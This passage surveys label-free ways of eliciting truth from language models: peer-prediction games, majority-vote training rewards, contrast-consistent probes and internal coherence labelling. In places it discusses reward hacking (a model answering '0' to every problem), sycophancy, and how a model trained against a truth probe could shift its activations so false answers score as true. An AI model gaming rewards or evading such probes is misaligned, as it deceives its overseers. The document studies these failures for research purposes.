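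The generator is randomly told to give a correct or an incorrect answer, and picks an answer from a list. The discriminator sees only that answer and guesses the instruction. Both players earn one point if the guess is right, so this is a coordination game. Asked where Barack Obama was born, the generator could say "Nairobi" when told to be correct and "Honolulu" when told to be incorrect. If the discriminator guesses "correct" when it sees "Nairobi" and "incorrect" when it sees "Honolulu", both earn the point every time, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

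To avoid such outcomes, Jacob and colleagues penalise each player for moving away from the model's initial probabilities. If the model initially favours Honolulu, the penalty steers the players towards an equilibrium in which "Honolulu" means "correct". Information about the truth therefore comes from the model's existing beliefs, and the reward only makes its two ways of answering agree. With a 13-billion-parameter model, the method raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 52% to 61%. On school mathematics problems it scored 23%, about the same as majority voting.

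Chen and colleagues object that a discriminator in this game can get a higher reward for accepting a false answer than for rejecting it. In their Peer Elicitation Games, several discriminators judge the generator's answers, and each discriminator's reward depends on the others' judgements. The reward is Kong's product of two determinants, so a discriminator that labels every answer "correct" gets zero.

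The procedure works in batches, usually of eight questions. The generator answers each question, and every discriminator labels each answer correct or incorrect. The method calculates the determinant payments and adjusts the discriminators' label probabilities by *online mirror descent*, which multiplies each probability by a factor that grows with the estimated benefit of using that label more often, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. If "correct" has a probability of 60% and a benefit one unit higher than "incorrect", a learning rate of 0.1 raises the probability to about 62%. After ten rounds of updates, the discriminators vote, and the generator earns a reward when the majority label matches the instruction it received. The updates change only these probabilities, not the models' parameters.

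Chen and colleagues used three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the majority vote after the updates was more accurate than either the consensus game or the best single discriminator:

| Benchmark | Consensus game | Best single discriminator before updates | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ARC-Easy | 88.6% | 90.4% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge | 77.5% | 82.9% | 87.0% |
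| MMLU | 59.7% | 62.7% | 70.7% |
| GPQA | 16.5% | 17.4% | 22.5% |

On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the gain of eight percentage points over the best single discriminator is substantial. The result on GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions, is less encouraging. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score 25%. Accuracy also fell slightly on the three harder benchmarks as batches grew. The researchers attribute this to more varied questions, which violate Kong's assumption that all the questions in a batch are alike.

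### Is honesty really the dominant strategy?

Chen and colleagues describe their method as "dominantly truthful", meaning that honesty gives a discriminator the highest expected payment whatever the others do. The claim follows from Kong's theorem and relies on the same assumptions. It also has the same exception for swapped labels, as they acknowledge.

The method rules out such swaps by restricting each discriminator to a neighbourhood of a reference policy, for example a truthful one. The convergence theorem states that the discriminators reach a unique, truthful equilibrium. But the determinant payments also allow equilibria in which everyone swaps labels or gives uninformative answers, so the truthful equilibrium can be unique only if the neighbourhood excludes the others. Like the consensus game, Peer Elicitation Games therefore need a starting point close to the truth, which the payments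 alone don't provide.

It is also unclear whether the accuracy gains come from honesty. If the models began by reporting their own judgements, an incentive for honesty should have left those reports unchanged. But one discriminator's accuracy on MMLU rose from 42% to 69%, close to that of the other two. Its initial answers may not have reflected everything it could judge, or the updates may have moved it towards its peers, and the benchmark results are compatible with both explanations.

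The generator receives a reward of one for matching the majority label and zero otherwise, much as in the consensus game, so it has no incentive to be right when most discriminators are wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the generator answers that a mouse running from a coyote is a learned behaviour. All three discriminators accept this wrong answer at first, and only one rejects it after the updates, so the majority label is still wrong. Determinant-based rewards can encourage the discriminators to be honest, but the final label is correct only if most honest discriminators are right.

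### Other uses of the same scores

*Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (2024) applies a score like Qiu and colleagues' to judgements such as academic peer reviews. Its method can also measure *conditional* mutual information, which counts only what the reviews share beyond some known information, such as superficial facts about the paper. In the restaurant example, if the predictor model were given the colour of the awning, reviews based on it would earn no credit. This removes the reward for an easily observed shared signal, but only if the evaluator has thought of that signal in advance. Changing to a smaller scoring model made little difference to the results, whereas size had a strong effect in the deception tests.

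In *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have several small models answer a mathematics problem in turn. Each model sees the earlier answers, and the last answer counts as the group's. The method scores every earlier answer by how much it raises the probability of the group's answer, then trains each model on its own response. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three benchmarks.

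However, the method gives the *most* training weight to the lowest-scoring responses. Feng and colleagues intend this to correct the models that disagree with the group. But their formula trains a model to reproduce the response it has just given, so a higher weight should reinforce a poor response. The models also see one another's answers, so their answers are not independent. The gains are real, but they are weak evidence about whether peer prediction payments work.

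Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) ran a clearer test in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to believe. The researchers gave a model true-or-false questions along with a user's opinion, and treated a group of its sampled responses as survey respondents. Each response contained an answer and a forecast of how often the group would answer "true". The researchers then used Prelec's truth serum to compute the training reward from these answers and forecasts.

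The share of answers that the model changed under pressure from a user fell from 23% to 4%, and its accuracy under that pressure rose from 80% to 93%. Two existing methods that train on correct answers achieved comparable results with considerably less computing power. The result fits the earlier distinction between honesty and true belief. Mytsyk and colleagues state that the score recovers the model's own belief, and that belief was often right before the user pushed the model towards the wrong answer.

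The researchers compared four peer prediction rules. Honesty is an equilibrium under all four, but only two reduced sycophancy. Those two give an answer a larger reward the rarer it is, and the researchers suspect that this, rather than the honest equilibrium, reduced sycophancy. They call this a conjecture because they tested only four rules on one dataset. If they are right, a proof that honesty is an equilibrium under a rule is a poor guide to whether that rule will work as a training reward.

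## Majority voting over a model's own answers

The best-known form of majority voting for language models is *self-consistency*, which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The user asks a model to reason step by step, samples many responses to the same question, and takes the most frequent final answer. The sampling is partly random, so the reasoning differs between responses. Majority voting needs no payment tables, forecasts or predictor model. Self-consistency improved the results of all four models that Wang and colleagues tested, without labels or further training.

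### What more votes can find

The usual argument for voting goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who analysed jury decisions in 1785. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each of K samples is correct with probability p, independently of the others. If K is odd, the probability that the majority is correct is

V(p) = Σ (K choose c) × pᶜ × (1 − p)ᴷ⁻ᶜ, summed over every c above K/2

Voting helps if p is above one half and does harm if it is below:

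| Chance that one sample is correct | Majority of 3 | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 40% | 35% | 25% | 2% |

With more than two possible answers, the correct one can win with less than half the votes. If 30% of samples name Canberra as Australia's capital and seven other cities get 10% each, a vote over many samples will almost certainly select Canberra, even though most samples are wrong.

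Condorcet's jurors are different people, but a language model's samples all come from the same probabilities, so drawing more of them only measures those probabilities more precisely. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) states formally that the majority answer converges to the model's most likely answer as the number of samples grows. If a model's most likely answer for the capital of Australia is "Sydney", drawing more samples makes the majority vote more likely to settle on that wrong answer.

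Majority voting may not improve a model's score even when its average accuracy is above 50%. Suppose a test has 100 two-answer questions, and the model answers correctly 90% of the time on 60 of them and 15% of the time on the other 40. A single sample per question scores 60% on average. A majority vote over many samples also scores about 60%, because it gets the first group right and the second group wrong. Condorcet's formula, applied to the 60% average, would predict a score close to 100%.

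### Turning the vote into a reward

Self-consistency leaves the model as it was. *Test-time reinforcement learning*, which Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed in *TTRL*, uses the vote to train it, on the same unlabelled questions that the model has to answer. The method samples a group of responses to each question, treats the most frequent answer as if it were correct, and gives each response a majority reward:

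reward = 1 if the response's answer matches the majority, and 0 otherwise

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that this training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's majority vote over 64 samples from 66.4% to 85.2% on MATH-500, a benchmark of competition math problems. The trained model's single responses were also more accurate on average than the original model's majority vote.

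*SeRL* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also had the model write most of its own training problems, starting from 500 examples. A Llama model with 3 billion parameters improved from 47.6% to 48.6% on MATH-500 after one round of majority rewards, and to 52.6% after three. One round of training on 7,500 problems with known answers gave 49.7%. Majority rewards thus came within 1.1 points of known answers after one round each. Their three-round score was higher than the known-answer score, but that comparison is unequal because the model trained on known answers for only one round.

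### A reward that confirms itself

Such gains are surprising, because on any single question the majority reward can only strengthen what the model already favours. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) derives this for a question with two possible answers, assuming training with group relative policy optimization. This common algorithm samples a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

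If C of the K samples are correct, one update changes the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p / (1 − p)), by

± η × √( C × (K − C) ) / K

where η is the learning rate. The sign is plus if the majority is correct and minus if it is wrong.

With three samples, two correct answers raise the log-odds by about 0.47η, and one correct answer lowers them by the same amount. If all three agree, the log-odds don't change, because every response received the average reward. When p is 60%, the probability of exactly two correct answers is 43.2% and the probability of exactly one is 28.8%. The average update is therefore positive, so p tends to rise, making the next correct majority more likely. When p is 40%, the two probabilities swap and p tends to fall.

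The same reasoning covers larger groups. A group with c correct answers and a group with K − c correct answers produce updates of equal size in opposite directions. When c is more than half of K, the first is more likely than the second by a factor of

( p / (1 − p) )²ᶜ⁻ᴷ

which is above one exactly when p is above one half. On average, training therefore pushes p towards one if it starts above one half and towards zero if it starts below.

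A rare correct answer also receives a severe penalty. If eleven of twelve samples give the same wrong answer, each of the eleven gets an adjusted reward of about +0.30, while the one correct sample gets −3.32. *JURY-RL* (2026) shows that this imbalance grows as agreement approaches unanimity, which leaves the model less variety to learn from.

### Close races settle early

The derivation describes the average update, but training uses a few random samples at a time. Even when p is 60%, more than a quarter of three-sample groups push the model away from the correct answer. A run of such groups early in training could lower p below 50%, after which the average update makes the correct answer less likely.

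In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied how often this happens. They used 500 ten-option multiple-choice questions and three models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. In the basic experiment, they trained a model on a single question until one option reached a probability of 95%, and then counted the question as locked in. In the sets of questions that they kept training on for 300 steps, no other option overtook any of the 1,792 locked-in answers.

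The outcome is usually settled long before that point. In one simulated example with two close leading options and groups of eight samples, the option that started second won 30% of the time, and the last change of leader typically came early in training. The chance of this happening depends on the initial gap between the leaders, the noise in the votes, and the model's shared parameters, because an update that lowers an unpopular option can also lower one of the leaders.

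Hwang and colleagues used these quantities to forecast the winners before training began. They measured the forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, so lower is better. In the single-question experiments, the forecasts' Brier scores were 0.057 to 0.084 lower than those of a statistical model fitted to the actual results, although Hwang and colleagues don't claim that the probabilities are well calibrated.

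For the smaller Qwen model, the most common initial answer was wrong and the second most common was right on 113 of the 500 questions, so it would sometimes help if the second overtook the first. But the reward does not make a helpful reversal more likely than a harmful one. He et al. found no reversals in 200 iterations with 1,024 samples per question, as one would expect when sampling noise is very small.

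In the experiments by Hwang and colleagues, the model answered with a single letter and no written reasoning, and training left out some of the safeguards that developers normally use to limit each update. Results may differ for longer answers.

### Two models that supervise each other

A second model can break the loop. In the method that Yang and colleagues call Co-RL, two models answer the same questions separately, and each earns a reward for matching the *other's* majority answer. If model A gives the correct answer with probability p_A and model B with probability p_B, then

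rate of change of p_A = q(p_A) × ( 2V(p_B) − 1 )

where q is always positive and V is Condorcet's formula. Model A therefore improves whenever B's majority is right more often than wrong, even if A itself favours the wrong answer. The same holds for B with the roles reversed.

Both models converge to the correct answer if p_A + p_B starts above one, and to the wrong answer if it starts below one. For example, if p_A starts at 0.9 and p_B at 0.2, B's votes lower p_A while A's votes raise p_B. Because p_A starts 0.4 above one half and p_B only 0.3 below it, p_B crosses one half first. After that, each model's votes raise the other's value.

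Yang and colleagues imagine a test in which the two models' values are 0.9 and 0.2 on half the questions and 0.2 and 0.9 on the other half. Each model would end up right on half the questions if trained alone, while both would be right on all of them if trained together. But if the values were 0.8 and 0.1 instead, each model would still be right on half the questions when trained alone, and both would be wrong on all of them when trained together. Exchanging votes helps if the right model's value tends to be further from one half than the wrong model's.

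For the experiments, Yang and colleagues paired a Qwen model with a Llama model, trained them on competition mathematics, and tested them on seven benchmarks in mathematics, coding and science. One model in each pair read reworded versions of the questions. The table gives average accuracy:

| Model | Before training | Own majority | Other model's majority | Known answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
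| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1% | 47.3% | 49.3% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7% | 43.1% | 43.9% | 43.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4% | 54.9% | 58.3% | 57.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7% | 46.1% | 47.7% | 47.1% |

Co-RL's advantage over training with known answers is only 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points, too little to suggest that another model's votes are a better reward than the correct answers. Its clearer advantage is stability compared with rewarding each model by its own majority vote, under which accuracy collapsed late in training for Qwen2.5-7B and declined steadily for Llama-3.1-8B. By the end, Co-RL was about 22 points ahead on MATH-500 for both models.

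Co-RL trains two models instead of one, so the researchers also ran a comparison that equalized the amount of training and the number of samples at test time. Pooled votes from the Co-RL pairs were still 2.0 to 3.1 points more accurate. The benefit depends on the two models making different mistakes, since a model learns nothing new from a partner that shares its errors.

### Why wrong votes can still help

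Both derivations treat each question separately, but developers normally train one set of parameters on many questions at once. Wilson and colleagues argue that this explains why majority rewards work better than the single-question analysis suggests. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own label accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem, and the other problems in the batch accounted for the rest.

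Wrong labels therefore matter mainly when they push the parameters in the same direction. If 100 labels each contribute a push of equal size, the total is 100 times as large as one push when they share a direction, but only about ten times as large when their directions are unrelated. Lessons that apply to many problems push in a shared direction, while mistakes peculiar to one problem push in unrelated directions, so these mistakes become relatively less important as the batch grows.

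To test this, Wilson and colleagues took responses from five models and calculated the updates that the majority labels and the correct labels would each produce. They then measured the cosine between the two updates, which is 1 if they point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. After they corrected for sampling noise, the estimates ranged from 0.997 to 1.013, all within statistical error of 1.

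They then deliberately corrupted correct labels, and the number of errors evidently mattered much less than whether the errors had something in common. Reversing 20% of the labels at random left the cosine at about 1. Reversing 20% by a rule that targeted the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones reduced it to 0.29. At about 30%, the same rule gave a cosine of −0.13, so the model would have moved slightly away from the truth.

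In one training run, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's majority vote was initially wrong on 66 of the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems with majority rewards, the vote was right on 13 of the 66, about three times as many as fresh samples alone would have corrected. This is direct evidence that training on majority votes for some problems can correct a model's most common answer on others.

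Training with correct labels still gave better final results. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of a 64-sample vote rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with majority rewards and to 84.5% with correct labels. The updates match closely at each step, but small differences can accumulate. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues examined, the errors added up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

The lock-in account fits better when a developer trains repeatedly on a few questions until the answers settle, particularly when the leading answers start nearly tied. If each batch instead contains many fresh and varied problems, and the model's mistakes are specific to each problem, cancellation is the better guide. Real training can fall between these cases. When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions together, the initial favourite won 68% of the time, compared with 83% when they trained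 on the same questions separately.

Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail on widely held misconceptions and on problems the model is given repeatedly. They did not test misconceptions, and they trained only one model, on mathematics.

### When every question rewards the same shortcut

Training on more questions can also make the results worse. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could earn a perfect majority reward by answering "0" to every mathematics problem. The preference for "0" need not be strong on any single problem. Ding (2026) explains in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* that a parameter that moves all answers the same way, such as towards one number, receives reward from every problem at once, whereas a parameter that affects one problem receives only that problem's share.

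Ding cites earlier experiments in which training was stable with up to 128 problems, but with 512 or more it regularly led to reward hacking, meaning high rewards without good answers. In Ding's own experiments, removing the direction that the problems shared prevented this collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. This is compatible with the results on cancelling errors. Adding problems dilutes mistakes that differ from problem to problem but strengthens a tendency common to all of them, and a short training run may end before that tendency takes over.

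Developers can guard against some shortcuts by discarding questions on which the samples agree too much or too little. Fang and colleagues used such a filter and found that removing it led to reward hacking. But the filter would also discard easy questions that the model answers correctly every time.

### Majority rewards as a form of peer prediction

A majority reward applies the output agreement rule from the history of peer prediction, which rewards plain agreement, to the model's own samples. The only difference is that output agreement compares each answer with another chosen at random, while the majority reward compares it with the most common answer. Suppose seven of twelve sampled answers are "Sydney" and five are "Canberra". With random matching, each "Sydney" would score 6/11 of a point on average and each "Canberra" 4/11. With the majority reward, they score one point and zero.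 Both rules give the more popular answer a higher reward, and neither corrects for agreement by chance.

The choice between majority voting and output agreement has some effect on training. One method that Wilson and colleagues tested picks a response at random and rewards every response that matches it, which is close to output agreement. The cosine similarity between its update and the correct update was 0.961, compared with 0.997 for the majority reward on the same responses. The random version favours popular answers on every question, while the majority version differs from the correct reward only where the majority is wrong.

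Dasgupta and Ghosh's correction, which subtracts matches across different questions, would remove the reward for always answering "0", but not the reward for repeating a wrong answer specific to one question, such as "Sydney". A model that has settled on a different wrong answer to each question gives matching answers within every question and almost never across questions, so it would still earn nearly the full point.

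The stronger guarantees of peer prediction do not apply here either, because they depend on peers who each have their own information. Kong's link between payment and accuracy, for example, requires errors to be independent once the true answer is fixed. Samples from one model do not meet this condition, even though they are drawn independently. If one sample is "Sydney", the model probably gives that answer a high probability, so the next sample is more likely to be "Sydney" too.

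## Probes that search a model's activations for truth

Peer prediction and majority voting start from a model's answers, whereas contrast-consistent search (CCS) ignores them and examines the model's activations. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* for cases where training has led a model to write things that conflict with what it has learned. Their example is a system trained to play games such as Diplomacy, in which players have reasons to lie. Such a system might write false messages while its activations still separate true statements from false ones.

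Burns and colleagues start from the fact that exactly one of a clear-cut statement and its negation is true. They argue that few other properties a model represents follow this rule, so searching the activations for a property that does should find truth without labels.

### From a question to a truth score

The researcher first writes out each yes-or-no question twice, once with each answer. "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? No" form a *contrast pair*. One of the two is true, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. The researcher then runs the model on both and records its activations at the end of each.

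These activations differ in two obvious ways, because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researcher normalises the activations by subtracting the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation and the average "No" activation from each "No" activation. Suppose that, along some direction, ending in "Yes" adds 5 and ending in "No" subtracts 5, while being true adds 1 and being false subtracts 1. A true "Yes" text then measures 6 and a false one 4. If "Yes" is correct for half the questions, the "Yes" average is 5, and subtracting it leaves +1 for true and −1 for false. The "No" texts end up with the same two values.

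The researcher then fits a linear probe, which turns the activations into a probability that the text is true:

p(x) = σ(θ · x + b)

Here x is the list of normalised activations, θ is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The weights define a direction, and a text's score depends on how far along that direction its activations lie.

Fitting the probe means choosing θ and b to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the pairs:

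loss = [ p(Yes) − (1 − p(No)) ]² + min{ p(Yes), p(No) }²

The first term measures consistency. It is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, which is the requirement of negation consistency. The second measures confidence, and without it a probe could get a perfect loss by answering 50% to everything. The table shows the loss for four possible pairs of probabilities:

| p(Yes) | p(No) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
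|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To answer the question, the method averages p(Yes) and 1 − p(No). In the first row this gives (0.9 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.85, so the answer is "Yes".

### Which end means "true"

The first and last rows of the table have the same loss but give opposite answers. Minimizing the loss can identify a direction that separates the two halves of each pair, but it doesn't determine which end of that direction means "true". Peer prediction has the same ambiguity, since agents who all swap "true" and "false" usually earn as much as honest ones.

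In their experiments, Burns and colleagues scored both readings against the correct answers and kept the better one. This uses very little information from the answer key, but a developer with no answers couldn't do it. They also describe a way to choose between the readings without labels. Suppose the probe puts "Canberra is the capital" and "Sydney is the capital" at opposite ends. One of the two must be false, so the claim that *both* are the capital is false, and whichever end it falls on is the false end. This works in principle because swapping "true" and "false" would turn "and" into "or". It requires the model to represent the truth of combined statements, and the probe to have found truth.

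### What the first experiments found

Burns and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets, whose tasks included judging whether a review was favourable and answering questions about a passage. They left one model out of the averages because its training had included most of the datasets. For the other five, the probes were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, corrected for any general preference for one answer. A probe fitted with the correct labels reached 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that the label-free search missed.

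In another test, the researchers placed absurd questions and answers before each real question, including a claim that the 1992 Olympics took place on the moon. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while its probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is consistent with the probe reading knowledge that the output doesn't show. However, the absurd text did little to reduce most other models' accuracy, and correct answers in the same position had much the same effect as false ones. The strangeness of the input may therefore explain the drop better than any tendency to imitate falsehoods. They did not test models that lie deliberately.

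Principal component analysis (PCA), a simpler method that finds the direction along which data varies most, did almost as well. Applied to the differences between the two halves of each pair, it averaged 70.1% without using the loss. This suggests that the accuracy comes mostly from the contrast pairs rather than the loss, and that truth is easy to find when little else differs between the two halves.

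### Any yes-or-no property can satisfy the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve the best possible loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of a question, even one unrelated to truth. For example, a probe could give "Yes" a probability of 1 and "No" a probability of 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and do the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to one and the smaller is always zero, so both terms of the loss are zero, even though the probe's answers depend only on the number of letters.

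Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. It uses a corrected confidence term, because the original rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1. The corrected term squares the smallest of p(Yes), p(No), 1 − p(Yes) and 1 − p(No). With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is now 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Replacing each probability p with 1 − p gives 0.1 and 0.8, which reverses the answer but leaves the loss at 0.02. The same replacement works for any selection of questions, so for every probe and every possible set of answers, there is a probe that gives those answers with the same loss.

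Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that these probes may not be linear, and that fitting may never find them. A linear probe can use only properties that the model represents along some direction, so it probably can't use the number of letters. Still, the theorems show that the loss can't explain why a probe finds truth. A probe that finds truth does so because truth is more prominent in the activations than other properties with the same structure.

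### Probes that found a random word or someone's opinion

To test whether another feature could stand out more than truth, Farquhar and colleagues added distractions to film reviews and asked whether each review was positive or negative. In one experiment, they put "Banana" at the end of half the prompts and "Shed" at the end of the rest. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, the label-free methods did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and many of the CCS probes identified the inserted word with 100% accuracy.

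This is surprising because both halves of a contrast pair contain the same word. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* that this happens because a model may also represent combinations of features, such as whether the text pairs "Banana" with "positive" or "Shed" with "negative". Exactly one half of each contrast pair has this property, just as exactly one half is true.

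Real data rarely contains such an arbitrary marker, so the next experiment used an opinion instead. The prompt described a fictional expert, Alice, whom everyone copies, and stated her randomly chosen view of the review. The probes mostly learned to predict Alice's view instead of the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probes may have detected only whether the prompt used the same word twice, as in "Alice thinks it is positive" followed by "I think it is positive". The experiment shows that the probes did not reliably find the review's sentiment, but not that they detected the beliefs of a simulated character.

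A third experiment did not state Alice's opinion. The task was to identify the topic of a text, and the examples showed Alice answering correctly except when the topic was a company, because she disliked capitalism. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights, and they did well on other topics. PCA usually gave the correct answer.

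The character is a harder problem than the random word because beliefs, like truth, follow logical rules. If Alice believes a statement, she presumably disbelieves its negation, and her beliefs would probably also satisfy any other rule a researcher added to the loss. The conjunction test described above wouldn't expose the mistake either, because it would correctly identify which end of the direction meant "Alice thinks this is true".

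### Removing distractions before fitting the probe

Laurito and colleagues proposed *cluster normalisation* to fix this. For each contrast pair, they average the activations of the two halves. Truth should largely cancel out in this average because one half is true and the other false, but the effect of a word that appears in both halves remains. They then use a clustering algorithm to group pairs with similar averages, which should put the "Banana" pairs in one group and the "Shed" pairs in another. They normalise each group separately, which removes the difference between the groups, and then fit the probe as usual.

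They tested this on film reviews with Mistral-7B:

| Distraction | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe fitted with labels |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |

These are large improvements in three of the four cases. Laurito and colleagues also found weaker distractions than Farquhar and colleagues had. With Mistral-7B, few probes followed Alice's stated opinion, and they could not reproduce the experiment with her unstated opinion on any of the three models they tried, so the original results may depend heavily on the model.

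Cluster normalisation did not stop a character in the prompt from changing CCS's accuracy. Laurito and colleagues asked Mistral-7B to judge claims that included common misconceptions, and sometimes introduced the answers as those of a careful Professor Smith. CCS was right 66% of the time with a plain prompt and 76% with the professor, and cluster normalisation left both figures almost unchanged. If CCS read a fixed store of knowledge, adding the professor should not have changed its accuracy. Cluster normalisation can remove a distraction that splits the data into groups, but it can't separate a model's knowledge from what the model attributes to a character. Canavan and colleagues also tried it on some of their 2026 stress tests and concluded that it did not meaningfully change their results.

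### Is truth one of a few candidates?

Another reply is that only a few properties will satisfy the loss, so a researcher could list them and work out which one is the model's knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues attribute this view to a separate 2022 essay by Burns, and they disagree with it. They expect many candidates, because a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

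In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) removed each term of the CCS loss in turn, using Llama-2-7B and five datasets on which CCS works well. The confidence term mattered more than the consistency term, which expresses the logic of negation. Probes fitted with only the confidence term were right 81% to 100% of the time, compared with 60% to 70% for those fitted with only the consistency term. The confidence term favours directions along which the activations vary a lot, and in a good set of contrast pairs the direction that separates true from false is often one of these.

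They then replaced the search with an equation that can be solved exactly. It ranks directions by how strongly the two halves of each pair move in opposite ways, which gives an ordered list of candidates instead of a single probe that depends on its random starting weights. On one dataset, accuracy had varied from 49% to 90% depending on those weights.

The list was informative for COPA, a test in which the model chooses the more plausible cause or effect of an event. Ordinary CCS typically scored 55%, barely better than guessing. Schouten and Bloem read the examples at the extremes of the top direction and saw that it separated pleasant options from unpleasant ones. The second direction predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, so truth was among the first few candidates, although ordinary CCS had mostly failed to find it.

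This supports Burns's view somewhat, but only on one dataset. On others, nothing ranked clearly above the rest, so there was no short list to check. Pleasantness is also easy for a person to recognise, but the beliefs of a well-informed character would look just like truth on every question the character gets right. A researcher could tell the two apart only by knowing the answer to a question the character gets wrong.

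Other recent results are mixed. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that CCS reached 67% accuracy on school mathematics problems, 63% on TruthfulQA (a test built around common misconceptions) and 53% on Alpaca (a comparison of chatbot responses). These figures are generous because they use the model's best layer and the better reading of each probe. *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (2025) builds new measures on CCS and treats the probe's output as the model's internal estimate of truth. The experiments with Alice are a reason to check that interpretation on each new dataset before relying on it.

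### Reading a belief and rewarding a report

A probe has one advantage over methods that reward answers, because fitting it neither changes the model's parameters nor rewards the model for having particular activations. A fixed model therefore has no reward to game and no peers to collude with, whereas a model trained with a majority reward can learn to answer "0" to every problem because that answer gets a higher reward. The fixed model's earlier training could still have made its knowledge hard to read, and Canavan and colleagues note that they did not test models that deliberately interfere with such methods.

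The advantage disappears if a developer uses the probe's score as a training reward. The activations then become a kind of report, because the model is rewarded for them. Training might raise the score as the developer intends, by making the model give answers that it represents as true. But it might also change how the model represents false answers. Suppose a false answer gives a weighted sum of −1.4, which the probe turns into a probability of 20%. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction enough to add 3.6 to the sum would raise the probability to 90%, but the answer would still be false. Since θ is only one direction among thousands, this shift might have little effect on anything else the model does.

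A developer could instead apply the probe to a frozen copy of the model, whose activations training can't alter. The model being trained could still learn to write false answers that the probe scores as true, for example by agreeing with whichever expert the prompt mentions. Refitting the probe from time to time might help, but a low loss would not show that the new probe still tracked truth.

Peer prediction has a theorem showing that honesty is an equilibrium under stated assumptions. The CCS loss has no such theorem, because it concerns the probabilities that a probe gives to two statements, not what a model gains by making one of them. A developer who doesn't use the probe in training, but tests many models with it and keeps only those that pass, would still tend to select models whose false answers the probe misses. This effect is much weaker than that of training against the probe.

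## Label sets chosen for internal coherence

The CCS loss requires only that a claim and its negation get confident, opposite labels, and many properties other than truth meet that requirement. Wen, Ankner and colleagues proposed internal coherence maximization (ICM) in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. ICM adds the requirement that the model can predict each label in a collection from all the others. It uses the probabilities the model assigns to words, so it needs no access to activations.

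The researcher supplies statements without saying which are true, and ICM labels each one "True" or "False". The researcher then trains the model on these labels as if they were correct. The model is usually a *base model*, which has been trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant.

### What counts as coherent

The mutual predictability of a labelled set D is

P(D) = Σᵢ log p( yᵢ given xᵢ and every other labelled statement in D )

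Here xᵢ is a statement and yᵢ is its label. To calculate one term, the researcher prompts the model with the other statements and their labels, followed by xᵢ, and records the probability that the model gives to yᵢ as the next word.

The sum is high when the labels follow a rule that the model can recognise, but several rules may fit the same statements:

| Statement | Correct | Names the best-known city | About Australia | Always "True" |
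|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | True | False | True | True |
| Sydney is the capital of Australia | False | True | True | True |
| Ottawa is the capital of Canada | True | False | False | True |
| Toronto is the capital of Canada | False | True | False | True |

ICM therefore subtracts a penalty I(D), which counts contradictory pairs of labels:

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

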